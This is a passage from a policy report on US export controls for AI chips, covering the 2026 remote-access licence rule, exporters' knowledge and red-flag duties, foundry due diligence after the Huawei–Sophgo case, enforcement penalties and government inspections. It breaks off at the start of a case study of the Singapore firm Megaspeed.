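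Section 744.24 also covers American chips built into a foreign-made system if the party reexporting or transferring the system knows of the prohibited use. The EAR normally exempt a foreign-made product if its controlled American content is below a set share of its value, often 25 per cent, but § 744.24 has no such minimum.

The licence requirement exempts one kind of work, "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows each user. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security.

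Officials will review applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial for chips sent to a Chinese company's own subsidiary in Singapore. The difference makes some sense, because a cloud provider can cut off a customer, whereas a subsidiary that owns its chips keeps them. But it conflicts with the stated aim of aligning the rules for rented and owned chips.

Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they must stop or "face future export restrictions". This penalty is unusual, because continuing without a required licence would ordinarily be a violation. The likely reason is that an operator who keeps serving an old customer neither moves a chip nor changes its use, so there may be no new transfer for BIS to punish. BIS can still refuse the operator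 its next generation of chips, which may hurt a growing data centre more than an ordinary penalty would.

### The threshold in chips

The number of chips the threshold allows is 12,000,000 divided by the TPP of one chip. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so 759 of them are just under the limit and 760 are over it. Under the EAR's instructions to licence applicants, in the August 2026 edition at CustomsMobile, aggregate TPP was likewise the sum of each chip's TPP.

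| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | about 2,370 | about 5,070 |
| H100 or H200 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| A chip just under the ceiling for case-by-case sale to China | 21,000 | about 570 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | about 335 |
| Rubin | about 140,000 | about 86 |

The figures for named chips come from Nvidia's published speeds. The B200 belongs to the Blackwell generation, which followed the H100 generation. Rubin is Nvidia's newest generation, and its figure uses the announced speed for training. Nvidia sells Rubin chips in racks of 72, so a Chinese customer reaches the threshold in its second rack. The ceiling of 21,000 comes from the January 2026 policy.

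The H20 row is partly hypothetical, because the chip's published specifications still seem to fall just short of the 3A090 entry. If so, § 744.24, which applies only to listed chips, doesn't cover H20s, however many a data centre rents out. The April 2025 notice wouldn't necessarily change this, because it concerned exports to Group D:5 countries and to companies based there, not to a Malaysian company that rents out chips. This may matter little in practice, since few H20s went to anyone but Chinese buyers.

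Together, 760 H100s can perform about 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second (12,000,000 divided by 16), and developers have trained many large models at that precision. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data. If they achieve 40 per cent of their peak, which is fairly typical, a customer could perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second, or 2.3 × 10^24 in a 90-day training run.

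A cluster at the threshold of 760 H100s can do a serious training run, but one far smaller than the largest. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for China with the same computing speed but slower links. V3 was among the best openly available models when it was released in December 2024. A cluster of 760 H100s would need about five months to repeat that run. In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS used 10^26 operations as its mark for the most advanced models, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A run of that size would take the same cluster more than ten years. To finish it in 90 days, a developer would need roughly 33,000 H100s, more than forty times the limit.

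BIS has set the limit well below what a leading developer needs. The limit is also low compared with the one in the supercomputer clause, which takes about 3,000 H200s in one hall to reach. A limit this low will bring in many firms that are far from the frontier, such as a Chinese carmaker working on driver assistance, and it will bring in more of them every year as chips improve.

### A catch-all clause without a weapons purpose

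In form, § 744.24 is a catch-all control in the broad sense, since the list alone requires no licence to send these chips to most countries. The duty to get one arises from the exporter's knowledge of how somebody will use them. The rule applies worldwide and, like the weapons clauses, still covers the goods after delivery.

Under the nuclear, missile and chemical clauses, the exporter must know something about a weapon, whereas under § 744.24 it must know where its customer's customer has its head office and how much computing power that company will get. A company therefore needs a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese hospital group that studies X-rays. It does not need one under this clause to rent 100 to a military laboratory, so the government has to rely on the older military and weapons clauses to stop that.

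In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justifies the rule by arguing that advanced models can support the development of weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, as well as cyber-espionage, cyber-attacks and disinformation. But the rule applies without anyone having to show that a given customer will do any of these things.

Nonproliferation rules already take nationality into account. The Nuclear Suppliers Group treats states without nuclear weapons differently from those with them, and the American nuclear clause exempts exports to certain countries. In both cases the country narrows a rule about purpose, whereas § 744.24 replaces purpose entirely with country and volume.

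The argument for replacing it is the same as for the supercomputer threshold: a head office and a number of chips are much easier to check than a purpose. Officials can still ask about purpose when they review each application, so the hospital group may well get its licence. The drawback is that the hospital now has to apply, which a purpose test at the start would have spared it, and the weight given to its purpose is up to officials who in the past have slowed or hurried decisions for reasons of trade diplomacy.

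That cost is easier to justify for very large clusters than for 86 chips.

### Ways round the rule, and what it costs

A Chinese developer could try to stay under the limit by splitting its orders. If it rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, it would have 7,000 chips, more than nine times the limit, and no operator would have exceeded it. This is harder for the largest training runs because the limit is so low. The 33,000 chips in the example above would have to come from more than forty operators. The chips in one training run must also exchange data constantly, which is slow between distant sites. If the operators connected their sites to speed this up, the sites might count as linked data centres.

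Splitting a job across sites works much better when the sites don't need to exchange data. Inference, which means running a finished model, is this kind of work. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* argues that inference has become critical to developing frontier models, because developers use it to produce synthetic data and in reinforcement learning. The rule covers inference as well as training, but each operator sees only its own customers, so nobody can see a customer's total use unless someone combines the operators' records.

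A customer could also hide its parent. The rule requires data centres and chip exporters to check for direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone in Group D:5 or Macau, which goes well beyond asking for a registered address. But the licence requirement depends on where a headquarters is located. If founders own a company personally and move its head office from Beijing to Singapore, it may no longer have a Chinese parent company. Due diligence would reveal the founders' nationality, but that would not clearly make a licence necessary. Resellers are less of a legal problem because the clause covers indirect access, but the company renting out the chips must still find out who is behind them.

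The exception for recommender systems is open to abuse because recommenders and language models can run on the same chips. A social media company could rent 5,000 chips to rank videos and use them at night to train a chatbot. That change of use would require a licence, but the operator would have to notice it. BIS can answer that recommendation is a huge and mostly harmless use of computing, and that without the exception officials would spend their time approving applications from online shops. That is a fair point about workload, but the exception makes the rule depend on what the chips are used for, which a size threshold was supposed to avoid, and it does so for companies with very large clusters.

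Lawyers have complained most pointedly about how the rule treats past conduct. Morrison Foerster objects that it makes "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely were lawful. The answer probably depends on what it means for a chip to be "for" a company. In the preamble, BIS says existing law requires a licence to export advanced chips "for" entities headquartered in Group D:5 or Macau. If an operator bought chips to fill one Chinese tenant's order, BIS could say that they were for the tenant all along. The operator could cite the opinions of 2009 and 2014 and reply that it had only sold a service. But those opinions address the service, not the earlier sale of the chips, so they don't settle the matter. The dispute matters because an operator that applies for a licence by February must in effect tell BIS about its existing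 customers.

It is also hard to see why a rule about new conduct needed to address old deployments. BIS did not need a new clause to stop them if they were already illegal, and if they were legal, operators who relied on two published opinions have a reasonable grievance.

Cloud companies have to check ownership and separate customers, and they may lose Chinese business to rivals that use non-American chips. No public estimate of that loss is available yet. The rule does not apply to small customers, and ABC News reports that data centres serving companies in the restricted countries must identify their end users, which a careful operator might do anyway. But a firm with sites in several countries cannot tell whether it is over the limit until it knows which sites are linked, and Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the aggregation method as subjects for public comment.

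The rule is already in force, but the comment period runs until 19 January 2027. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the department used its powers under the Export Control Reform Act to skip the usual consultation. BIS usually justifies this by saying that advance warning lets buyers hurry their purchases. That is a good reason for chips not yet shipped but a weak one for existing rentals, whose operators got three months' warning anyway.

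### Bills in Congress

Congress had been working on the same gap for longer. In 2025 Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, introduced the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Lawler told colleagues that the existing rules let China "access our tech through the cloud". The House passed the bill in mid-January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*) by 369 votes to 22 (Introl, *BIS Export Policy Shift*). By mid-November the Senate had not passed it.

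Senators have their own proposals, according to ABC News. One would let Congress review licences to export advanced AI chips to China. Another would ask the Commerce Department to track chips to keep them out of unauthorised places. A third would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers.

The House bill would still add to the controls in § 744.24. The clause applies only when a chip is exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. A data centre in Virginia that rents American chips to a Chinese company does none of these, so the rental seems to be outside the clause. A law on remote access itself could cover that rental too. Such a law would also be harder to undo than a BIS rule, which BIS can suspend in a trade negotiation, as it did with the Affiliates Rule after six weeks.

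## What exporters must know and find out

The clause on rented chips applies only if an exporter knows that a data centre will serve Chinese companies, and most other clauses in Part 744 also depend on what the exporter knows. Many exporters would avoid asking questions if ignorance exempted them from these clauses, so lawmakers have to decide how much ignorance to excuse.

### Awareness, suspicion and wilful avoidance

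An exporter has actual awareness if, for example, the buyer has told it that the goods are for a missile laboratory. Grounds for suspicion require only facts that would make a careful person doubt the customer's story. Some laws also treat an exporter as knowing what it deliberately avoided finding out.

The American definition of knowledge covers actual awareness and wilful avoidance. Knowledge of a circumstance includes "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence", according to the text quoted by NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a legal blog at New York University. Investigators can infer that awareness if the exporter consciously disregarded facts it had or wilfully avoided learning them. The high-probability test has been in the EAR since 1996. American law against bribing foreign officials contains the same test, and prosecutors have used it there for decades.

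The definition sets no threshold for a "high probability". BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed replacing the phrase with "more likely than not" and adding a "reasonable person" standard. The test would then have depended less on what the exporter realised and more on what a reasonable one would have realised. The EAR still use the older wording.

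Under European Union law, an exporter's duty arises when it is aware of a misuse, a term of knowledge that the current dual-use regulation doesn't define. In its 2024 guidelines on cyber-surveillance exports, the European Commission interpreted awareness as positive knowledge of the misuse, but added that exporters cannot simply remain passive. In Italy and Latvia, grounds for suspicion are enough to trigger the duty. An American exporter with knowledge of a misuse needs a licence at once, whereas a European one must first report what it knows and let its national authority decide whether a licence is needed.

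### One order under each standard

Suppose a firm registered in Manila six months ago orders 2,000 GPU servers from an American manufacturer. Each server holds eight H100s, so the order is for 16,000 chips and costs about $500 million. The firm has a one-page website and no visible customers.

Since November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security has required a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, whatever the seller knows, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. The rule does not cover the Philippines, so whether an order from Manila needs a licence can still depend on what the seller knows.

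The seller can ship under a test of actual awareness, because nothing in the order shows that the firm will serve Chinese companies or help a weapons programme.

Under a test of suspicion, the seller would have trouble justifying the sale, since few new firms spend half a billion dollars on equipment with no apparent user. But the suspicion must concern a use the law restricts. An empty website suggests resale more than missile design, so even an exporter under the Italian rule could argue that it had no grounds to suspect weapons use in particular.

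Under the EAR, the answer depends on what the seller learns and how it behaves. The bare facts are odd but probably do not amount to a high probability of a prohibited use. But if the buyer's engineer mentions a client in Shenzhen and the sales manager replies that there is no need to go into that, the manager has avoided a relevant fact, and investigators could infer knowledge from the exchange. The Chinese client would not have to be large to cause a problem, because the threshold in § 744.24 is about 760 H100s, less than 5 per cent of this order.

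Ignorance is not a complete defence, because liability is strict. If a buyer in Manila has a hidden Chinese parent, the headquarters test requires a licence for the sale even if the buyer deceived the seller.

### From a red flag to a decision

BIS has published "Know Your Customer" guidance on how an exporter should act when its duties depend on knowledge. The guidance does not change the EAR, but it shows what officials expect.

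The exporter first looks for red flags, meaning abnormal circumstances that suggest a prohibited use, user or destination. If it finds none, it may rely on what the customer says and has no general duty to verify it. If it finds one, it must inquire about the end use, the end user and the final destination, then reconsider everything it has learned. If the customer's explanation accounts for the flag, the sale can go ahead. If the exporter still has reasons for concern, it must either drop the sale or send BIS all the relevant information, normally in a licence application, and wait. An exporter that ships anyway risks officials later concluding that it had knowledge.

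BIS also warns exporters not to "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use a product. It usually treats such a policy as an aggravating factor. One employee's knowledge can also count as the company's, so a salesperson's doubts need to reach someone with the authority to stop the order.

Many of the flags on BIS's general list could apply to the sale of a pump or a machine tool. They include a small bakery that orders sophisticated lasers, a customer who declines routine installation, and a freight forwarder named as the final destination. In May 2025, BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added 11 flags for advanced chips and the data centres that use them, along with seven checks that companies should make on new customers. Five of the flags could apply to the Manila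 order.

| Red flag | What the seller can check | What might clear it |
|---|---|---|
| The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022 | Date of incorporation, business licence, owners | Known investors and managers who have run data centres before |
| The company has little or no presence online | Company registers, and differences between language versions of its website | Contracts with customers whom the seller can contact independently |
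| The seller cannot tell where the ultimate parent has its headquarters | Ownership records for each company in the chain | Documents that identify the owners at every level |
| The data centre cannot affirm that it has enough power, cooling and space | A written attestation, a site visit or an independent auditor | A finished hall and a contract for enough electricity |
| The cloud provider cannot affirm that its users are not headquartered in China | An attestation and details of the intended users | Signed agreements with identifiable users elsewhere |

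The last column is illustrative, because BIS leaves exporters to judge whether an explanation is good enough.

The power check is probably the most useful for this order. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 2,000 servers need about 20 megawatts before cooling. BIS recommends additional scrutiny of data centres with the infrastructure for more than 10 megawatts of such servers. If the Manila firm's only address is an office with an ordinary electricity connection, the servers must be going somewhere else. But a genuine data centre can also serve prohibited customers, and the seller can't identify them from a power contract.

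The seller depends largely on attestations for that. BIS suggests asking cloud providers to attest that they are not giving Chinese companies access to advanced chips for training AI models. A determined smuggler would sign, but a false attestation is evidence of deceit in a later prosecution, and BIS says that unwillingness to sign may itself be a red flag.

Some of the new flags are very broad. The flag for customers that received no advanced chips before October 2022 covers every AI company founded since then. Another covers customers that received such chips before that date and bought significantly more afterwards, which includes much of the industry. A seller that treated either flag as a reason to refuse a sale would turn away most of its customers.

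### How much a flag proves

An exporter should investigate a flag rather than treat it as proof, because most flagged buyers may be honest. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 buyer in 200 diverts chips, and that a check flags 80 per cent of diverters and 5 per cent of honest buyers. Only about 7 per cent of flagged buyers would then be diverters.

Among 2,000 buyers there are 10 diverters, and the check flags 8 of them. It also flags about 100 of the 1,990 honest buyers. Only 8 of the 108 flagged buyers, or about 7 in 100, are therefore diverters:

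0.005 × 0.80 ÷ (0.005 × 0.80 + 0.995 × 0.05) = 0.004 ÷ 0.05375 ≈ 7.4 per cent

The flag raises the estimated probability of diversion about fifteenfold, to 7 per cent. That justifies asking questions, but it is hardly a "high probability", so the flag alone does not give the exporter knowledge. If the exporter refused every flagged buyer, it would turn away about 100 honest customers to stop 8 diverters, and it would still supply the other 2.

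A second check helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. If it were equally accurate, it would leave about 6 diverters and 5 honest buyers under suspicion, so 56 per cent of those buyers would be diverters. That would satisfy the "more likely than not" test BIS proposed in 2004, though an exporter could still dispute whether it is a high probability. In practice the errors are often related. A front company that can produce a convincing lease can usually produce a convincing customer contract too, so the seller learns more from a site visit than from a second document.

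The result also depends heavily on who the buyers are. If 1 in 10 new firms placing very large orders were a diverter, 64 per cent of the firms flagged by the same check would be diverters. An exporter should therefore spend most of its effort on customers like the Manila firm. Counting buyers can also mislead, because one missed order for 16,000 chips matters more than dozens of missed orders for eight chips each.

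### How Huawei obtained chips from TSMC

In 2023 and 2024 TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker, made AI chips for a customer it was not supposed to supply. It had cut off Huawei in 2020 but continued to work for other Chinese chip designers, including Sophgo, a company linked to Bitmain, which makes chips for mining cryptocurrency.

A chip designer sends its design to a foundry, which makes the chips, called dies at this stage, on silicon wafers. The foundry or a separate packaging company then joins the dies to memory and connections to make finished processors. According to the House Select Committee on China (*Moolenaar*, 2026), Huawei used Sophgo as a front company to obtain millions of dies for its Ascend AI processors from TSMC.

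The TechInsights teardown of October 2024 revealed the arrangement. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* identifies the chips made for Sophgo as Huawei's Ascend 910B. Huawei already had the dies by the time TSMC told the US government about the discovery and cut off Sophgo, which denied dealing with Huawei. In November, the Commerce Department sent TSMC a notice restricting its supply of advanced AI chips to other Chinese customers, two months before the department listed Sophgo.

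No public evidence shows that TSMC knew it was working for Huawei, so the argument is about what it should have noticed. Since October 2023, one red flag for foundries had been an order from a Chinese customer for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. BIS later concluded that this flag was too weak. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) notes that a chip with fewer transistors could still exceed the list's performance thresholds. A customer could also order a die just under the limit and have another company package it into a more powerful product.

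Closer inspection would not necessarily have solved the problem. According to BIS, contracts could forbid a foundry from analysing a customer's confidential design file, and it can be hard to work out a chip's performance from the file anyway. A foundry may therefore have had neither the right nor the means to test false information it received, so accepting that information does not necessarily mean it avoided the truth.

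In December 2024 BIS added a red flag for new customers who request something that the supplier designed or modified for a company now on the Entity List. It might have helped TSMC with Sophgo if TSMC's engineers had compared Sophgo's design with the Ascend chips they had made for Huawei before 2020. It would not help if Huawei used a foundry that had never worked for it.

The list's licence requirement for a powerful AI chip going to China applies whether or not the supplier knows how powerful the chip is, so even an honest mistake could be expensive. A letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), cites an April 2025 Reuters report that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more.

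### The foundry presumption

In January 2025 BIS stopped relying on foundries to spot suspicious orders and began requiring them and packaging companies to presume that certain chips were controlled AI chips unless they could show otherwise. According to the law firm WSGR, the presumption covers logic chips (those that process data rather than store it) made with a "16/14 nanometer node" process or anything more advanced, or with non-planar transistors, which have a three-dimensional structure. A foundry always knows which process it used, so it doesn't have to rely on its customer's claims about that.

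This definition also covers the processors in ordinary phones and laptops, so BIS provided three ways to overcome the presumption.

- An approved or authorised designer can attest that the chip's performance is below the list's thresholds. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* notes that a datasheet can serve for this.
- The foundry can package the chip itself, outside Macau and Group D:5, and attest that the finished product has fewer than a set number of transistors, initially 30 billion.
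- A packaging company that BIS has approved can make the same attestation.

The foundry can estimate a die's transistor count by multiplying its area by the transistor density of the process. At 90 million transistors per square millimetre, a die of 300 square millimetres has about 27 billion, which is below the limit. If the customer puts two of these dies in one package, the total is 54 billion and the presumption stands. This is why the attestation covers the finished product, and why BIS wants it to come from a packager it trusts.

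The original list of approved designers had 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple, and the list of packagers had 24. Companies with Chinese headquarters or parents are not eligible for either list. Designers from Taiwan and many allied countries could be "authorised" for a time without individual approval, but the foundry had to report on them every quarter. The report includes a form with questions about matters such as the customer's legitimacy and apparent overpayment, and an unresolved "yes" is a red flag.

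Under the knowledge standard, a foundry may sell to a front company that has good documents and raises no red flags, so better concealment makes a lawful-looking sale more likely. The presumption instead stops a sale when information is missing, until someone obtains a licence or supplies the evidence. This puts the burden on the designer and the packager, who know most about the finished chip, and the government no longer has to prove what the foundry knew.

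This rule would have made it harder for an order like Sophgo's to go through. As a Chinese company, Sophgo could not have become an approved or authorised designer, so TSMC would have had to supply the transistor count itself or get it from an approved packager. If the finished chip had been over the limit, the order would have required a licence. But the presumption would not expose a false statement by a packager, and it does not establish who will use a chip after it is sold.

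The foundry rule presumed that a chip was on the control list, but it also depended on the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export listed chips to almost every country. After the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a foundry could argue that it needed no licence to send dies to an unvetted designer in, say, Singapore.

Members of Congress complained repeatedly about this gap in 2026. The Star's *US lawmakers urge tighter rules on contract chipmakers* (2026) reports that Senators Jim Banks and Andy Kim wrote to BIS in June about foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms that order custom chips. Warren's letter followed in July, and Representative John Moolenaar asked BIS in August to confirm that the foundry rule was still in force. Moolenaar acknowledged that many companies already seemed to be acting as if it were, so the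 gap may have done less damage in practice than the legal position suggests. According to Warren, Jeffrey Kessler of BIS had testified that supplying AI chips to a Chinese front company would violate the controls. That is correct, but the presumption was meant for cases where the foundry doesn't recognise the customer as a front company.

The November 2026 rule repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and kept the presumption, but reduced the ways to overcome it. Morrison Foerster explains that the change affects chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorised, and depends on where the designer is located or its ultimate parent is headquartered. A packager's transistor count therefore no longer helps some designers as it did. The South Korean trade press report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes a sharp cut in the fast track through approved packagers, intended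 to stop Chinese firms from ordering through shell companies in third countries. It also reports concern that Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies will lose business.

Reversing the burden disadvantages those companies, as well as any honest start-up in Singapore that must wait for a licence while an approved competitor goes straight into production. This disadvantage is easier to accept for chipmaking than for most trade because very few foundries can make advanced chips. BIS can supervise a handful of foundries and a few dozen packagers, but it would struggle to supervise every company that resells a server.

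### Resellers between the maker and the user

Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that will use them, but many pass through server builders, distributors and resellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a market with a few major distributors and many smaller, scattered resellers. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a resale unless they had knowledge of the intended diversion. Foreign resellers are liable under the EAR too, but American investigators may need help from another government to inspect their records or arrest anyone.

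Each sale in such a chain can therefore look reasonable to the seller. The server builder sells to an established distributor, and the distributor sells to a reseller with a real office. Only the reseller deals with the Manila firm, and the reseller may have the smallest compliance staff and the most to gain from the order. BIS tries to pass the duty down the chain by suggesting that customers promise to comply with the EAR and impose the same terms on their own buyers, but this still depends on the last company to make the promise keeping it.

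Avellar and Grunewald propose that exporters use software to search corporate filings for hidden links between buyers and restricted companies. They rate such enhanced customer checks as moderately effective, and comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business as less effective. Both methods are mainly useful before export, because they cannot detect whether the buyer later resells the goods.

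The seller's own staff may also be part of the scheme. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. If the allegations are true, asking customers better questions would not have stopped the scheme.

Nuclear suppliers have had the same problem. MKS Instruments, an American company, makes pressure gauges that can be used in uranium enrichment. Applicants for export licences had to say who would use the gauges, and employees at the company's Shanghai subsidiary obtained licences by naming companies that were not the real customers. Some gauges reached Iran. In 2014 a US court sentenced the subsidiary's sales manager to 34 months in prison. Prosecutors did not charge MKS itself.

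### Lost sales, penalties and the reward for not asking

A seller that investigates a customer pays for the investigation and may lose the sale, while the benefit goes mostly to the public. Penalties are supposed to correct this, but their size relative to the sales varies a lot.

*Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in 'illicit' sales* (Morales, 2026) reports that the German company agreed in June 2026 to pay $36 million over $72 million of sales to Huawei between 2020 and 2024. The penalty was 50 cents per dollar of sales. Cadence, whose staff had long known who its disguised customer was, paid about three dollars per dollar of sales.

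Suppose a company earns a profit of 20 cents on each dollar of a doubtful sale and cares only about money. A penalty on the Bosch scale would deter the sale only if the chance of punishment were above 40 per cent (0.20 ÷ 0.50), while a penalty on the Cadence scale would deter it at about 7 per cent. The calculation leaves out legal fees, damage to the company's reputation and the possibility of prison for its managers, all of which make a violation less attractive. It also leaves out the delay before punishment, which makes a violation more attractive. Cadence paid a decade after its first unlawful shipments.

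Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy* reports that Bosch cooperated with the government and became the first company to avoid criminal prosecution under a new Justice Department policy. Its lower penalty was meant to encourage companies to help investigators, who would otherwise never learn of many violations. But if the discount is too generous, a company can make the sale first and cooperate later. The two cases also involved different conduct, so the gap between their penalties reflects more than the discount.

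Recent enforcement has been heavier overall. In a joint November statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants in six investigations into chip smuggling under the Trump administration, involving billions of dollars' worth of chips. They also claimed an eighteen-fold increase in the Commerce Department's monetary penalties compared with the Biden administration. The number of defendants is better evidence of deterrence for individuals than the growth in penalties, since one or two large settlements can make up most of the total. Neither figure shows what share of smugglers get caught, which a company would need to know for the calculation above.

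The knowledge standard can also put careful exporters at a disadvantage. An exporter has no general duty to verify a customer's story unless there are red flags. One that asks more questions anyway finds more flags, and each flag it fails to resolve is possible evidence against it, while a less curious competitor may have fewer unresolved flags on record. The ban on self-blinding is meant to remove this advantage, but it is easier to prove that a manager told staff not to ask than that nobody thought of asking. The May 2025 guidance helps by listing specific questions, so a seller of 2,000 servers would now have trouble explaining why it never asked about electricity.

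Companies sometimes change after a scandal. Leybold, a German maker of vacuum equipment, had supplied goods that ended up in Iraq's weapons programmes. In the early 1990s it adopted a policy of putting nonproliferation before profit and began reporting suspicious enquiries to the German government. Leybold could refuse secret nuclear programmes without losing much ordinary business, because they were a small market for vacuum pumps, but a chip company's doubtful customers may be among its largest. Nvidia put Megaspeed, a big customer in Singapore, on its "no sell" list in June 2025, the month after Commerce Department investigators asked for its records.

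Small exporters are more likely to make the opposite mistake of refusing legitimate sales. A large manufacturer can spread the cost of lawyers and ownership databases over thousands of orders, but a reseller with 40 customers may find it cheaper to refuse everyone from a region. Larger suppliers do this too, as Crosignani and colleagues found among American firms whose Chinese customers BIS had listed. The government receives no report of the legitimate sales that exporters decline, so its enforcement figures omit them.

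## What governments must know: intelligence and inspections

A careful exporter can question its customer, but it cannot see what the customer has ordered from other suppliers or what customs officers recorded when the goods reached a foreign port. Officials can sometimes see this information. Before officials can send a notice, list a company or refuse a licence, someone has to collect and connect these facts, preferably before the goods are shipped.

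### Where the information comes from

Shipping records are the most routine source. American exporters must file shipment details electronically before the goods leave. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS and the customs service can consult these filings, which are not public. The filings list the buyer the exporter declared. An analyst can use them to spot a small company ordering a surprising number of servers, but not to find out who is behind the company.

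Foreign trade records can show where the goods went next. C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that travelled through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of some $270,000 each, which is roughly the price of one eight-chip server. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the trade, partly because it counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly. This method works best against small smugglers who describe their cargo honestly, because anyone moving thousands of servers has good reason to mislabel them.

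Companies also supply information, sometimes because investigators demand it and sometimes voluntarily, as Leybold did when it began reporting suspicious enquiries to the German government. Outsiders can also discover a violation by chance. Engineers at TechInsights, which had no part in TSMC's sales to Sophgo, found the chip inside a Huawei processor.

An end-use check can produce evidence even when officials never find the goods. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed two companies in the United Arab Emirates, Mega Fast Cargo and Mega Technique General Trading, because they had repeatedly stalled or given false, misleading or incomplete information during such checks. Mega Fast Cargo had also shipped American goods to Russia. BIS needs only "specific and articulable facts" to list a company (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), and lying to an inspector can be such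 a fact, so it did not have to trace any particular item.

American officials have no power to search a warehouse in another country, so they need help from its government. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said Washington wanted servers with Nvidia chips to reach their declared destinations and not "suddenly move to another ship" (Fortune, 2025). Zafrul had formed a task force with the digital minister to tighten the rules for data centres. Host governments have mixed motives, because data centres also bring them investment.

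Intelligence services can learn of purchases that look innocent to the companies involved. In October 2003 American and British intelligence traced thousands of centrifuge parts to the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship on its way from Dubai to Libya. At the governments' request the owner diverted the ship to Taranto in Italy, where officials removed the parts. A Malaysian engineering company had made them to order, and said it had believed they were for the oil and gas industry. The tip came from long surveillance of Abdul Qadeer Khan's network, not from an exporter's screening. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, was selling centrifuge technology to Libya. German intelligence similarly gave the warning that stopped Optronic's tubes in Egypt.

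Officials can use an intelligence tip more easily to stop a cargo than to refuse an export licence. They can stop the cargo without explaining how they knew about it, but an exporter who is refused a licence will want reasons, and those reasons may expose an informant.

### Pooling information in the Australia Group

Governments pass urgent tips directly to one another, as Germany did with France over the tubes. They share less urgent information at the Australia Group's regular meetings. According to Brockmann, participants in the group's Information Exchange discuss particular countries and share risk assessments and trends in illicit procurement. In the Enforcement Exchange, customs and enforcement officers, prosecutors and intelligence officers present case studies and compare how they detected and prosecuted violations.

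The Australia Group meets too rarely for governments to rely on it to intercept a ship. It is more useful for teaching officials what to look for. If one government discovers that a weapons programme has begun to order 19-litre fermenters through catering suppliers, for example, licensing officers elsewhere can watch for the same pattern. Russia participates in the other three main export control regimes but not in this one, which probably makes members franker about their cases.

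### One bureau and a very large number of chips

According to Avellar and Grunewald, BIS was struggling in July 2026 even with its existing verification methods, largely because of a small budget and outdated technology. They think the $450 million that the Trump administration has requested for the bureau in fiscal year 2027 would not fully close the gap. That money also has to pay for licensing and for policing every other dual-use product. Megaspeed, a single customer, reportedly bought $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware in less than three years, about ten times the annual budget request.

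Inspectors don't have to look at every chip, however. Imagine that a company has bought 136,000 chips, Megaspeed's reported total, and has secretly sent a tenth of them to China. Inspectors pick 30 serial numbers at random from the full list of purchases and ask to see those chips. The chance that all 30 are present is

0.9^30 ≈ 0.04

so the inspectors have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If the company had sent away only 1 chip in 100, they would need a sample of about 300 for a 95 per cent chance. That is still a manageable number, and 1 per cent of this total is 1,360 chips, enough for a serious training run.

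The arithmetic works only if the inspectors have a complete list of serial numbers and can recognise a fake. BIS often lacks such a list, because its licence applications and export filings record what exporters have shipped over time, not what is at a site today. Avellar and Grunewald point out that its ordinary record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Some foreign data centres must keep such logs and report twice a year, but only because BIS has approved them in advance to receive chips under its Validated End User programme. For other buyers, an inspector may have only a rough idea of how many chips should be there, though even that can be enough if the building is obviously too small to hold them.

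The bureau also has to decide which of many buyers to visit, and for that it depends on the sources described above.

### Megaspeed, 2023 to 2026

Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that rents out computing power, has Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, among its customers. Tom's Hardware describes Megaspeed as Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia and reports that it was formerly 7Road International, a Chinese gaming company with ties to the state. The case shows that officials can suspect a company for a long time before a formal control stops a sale. By 8 December 2026, no court had found that Megaspeed broke American law.

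#### 2023 and 2024: large purchases and a first suspicion

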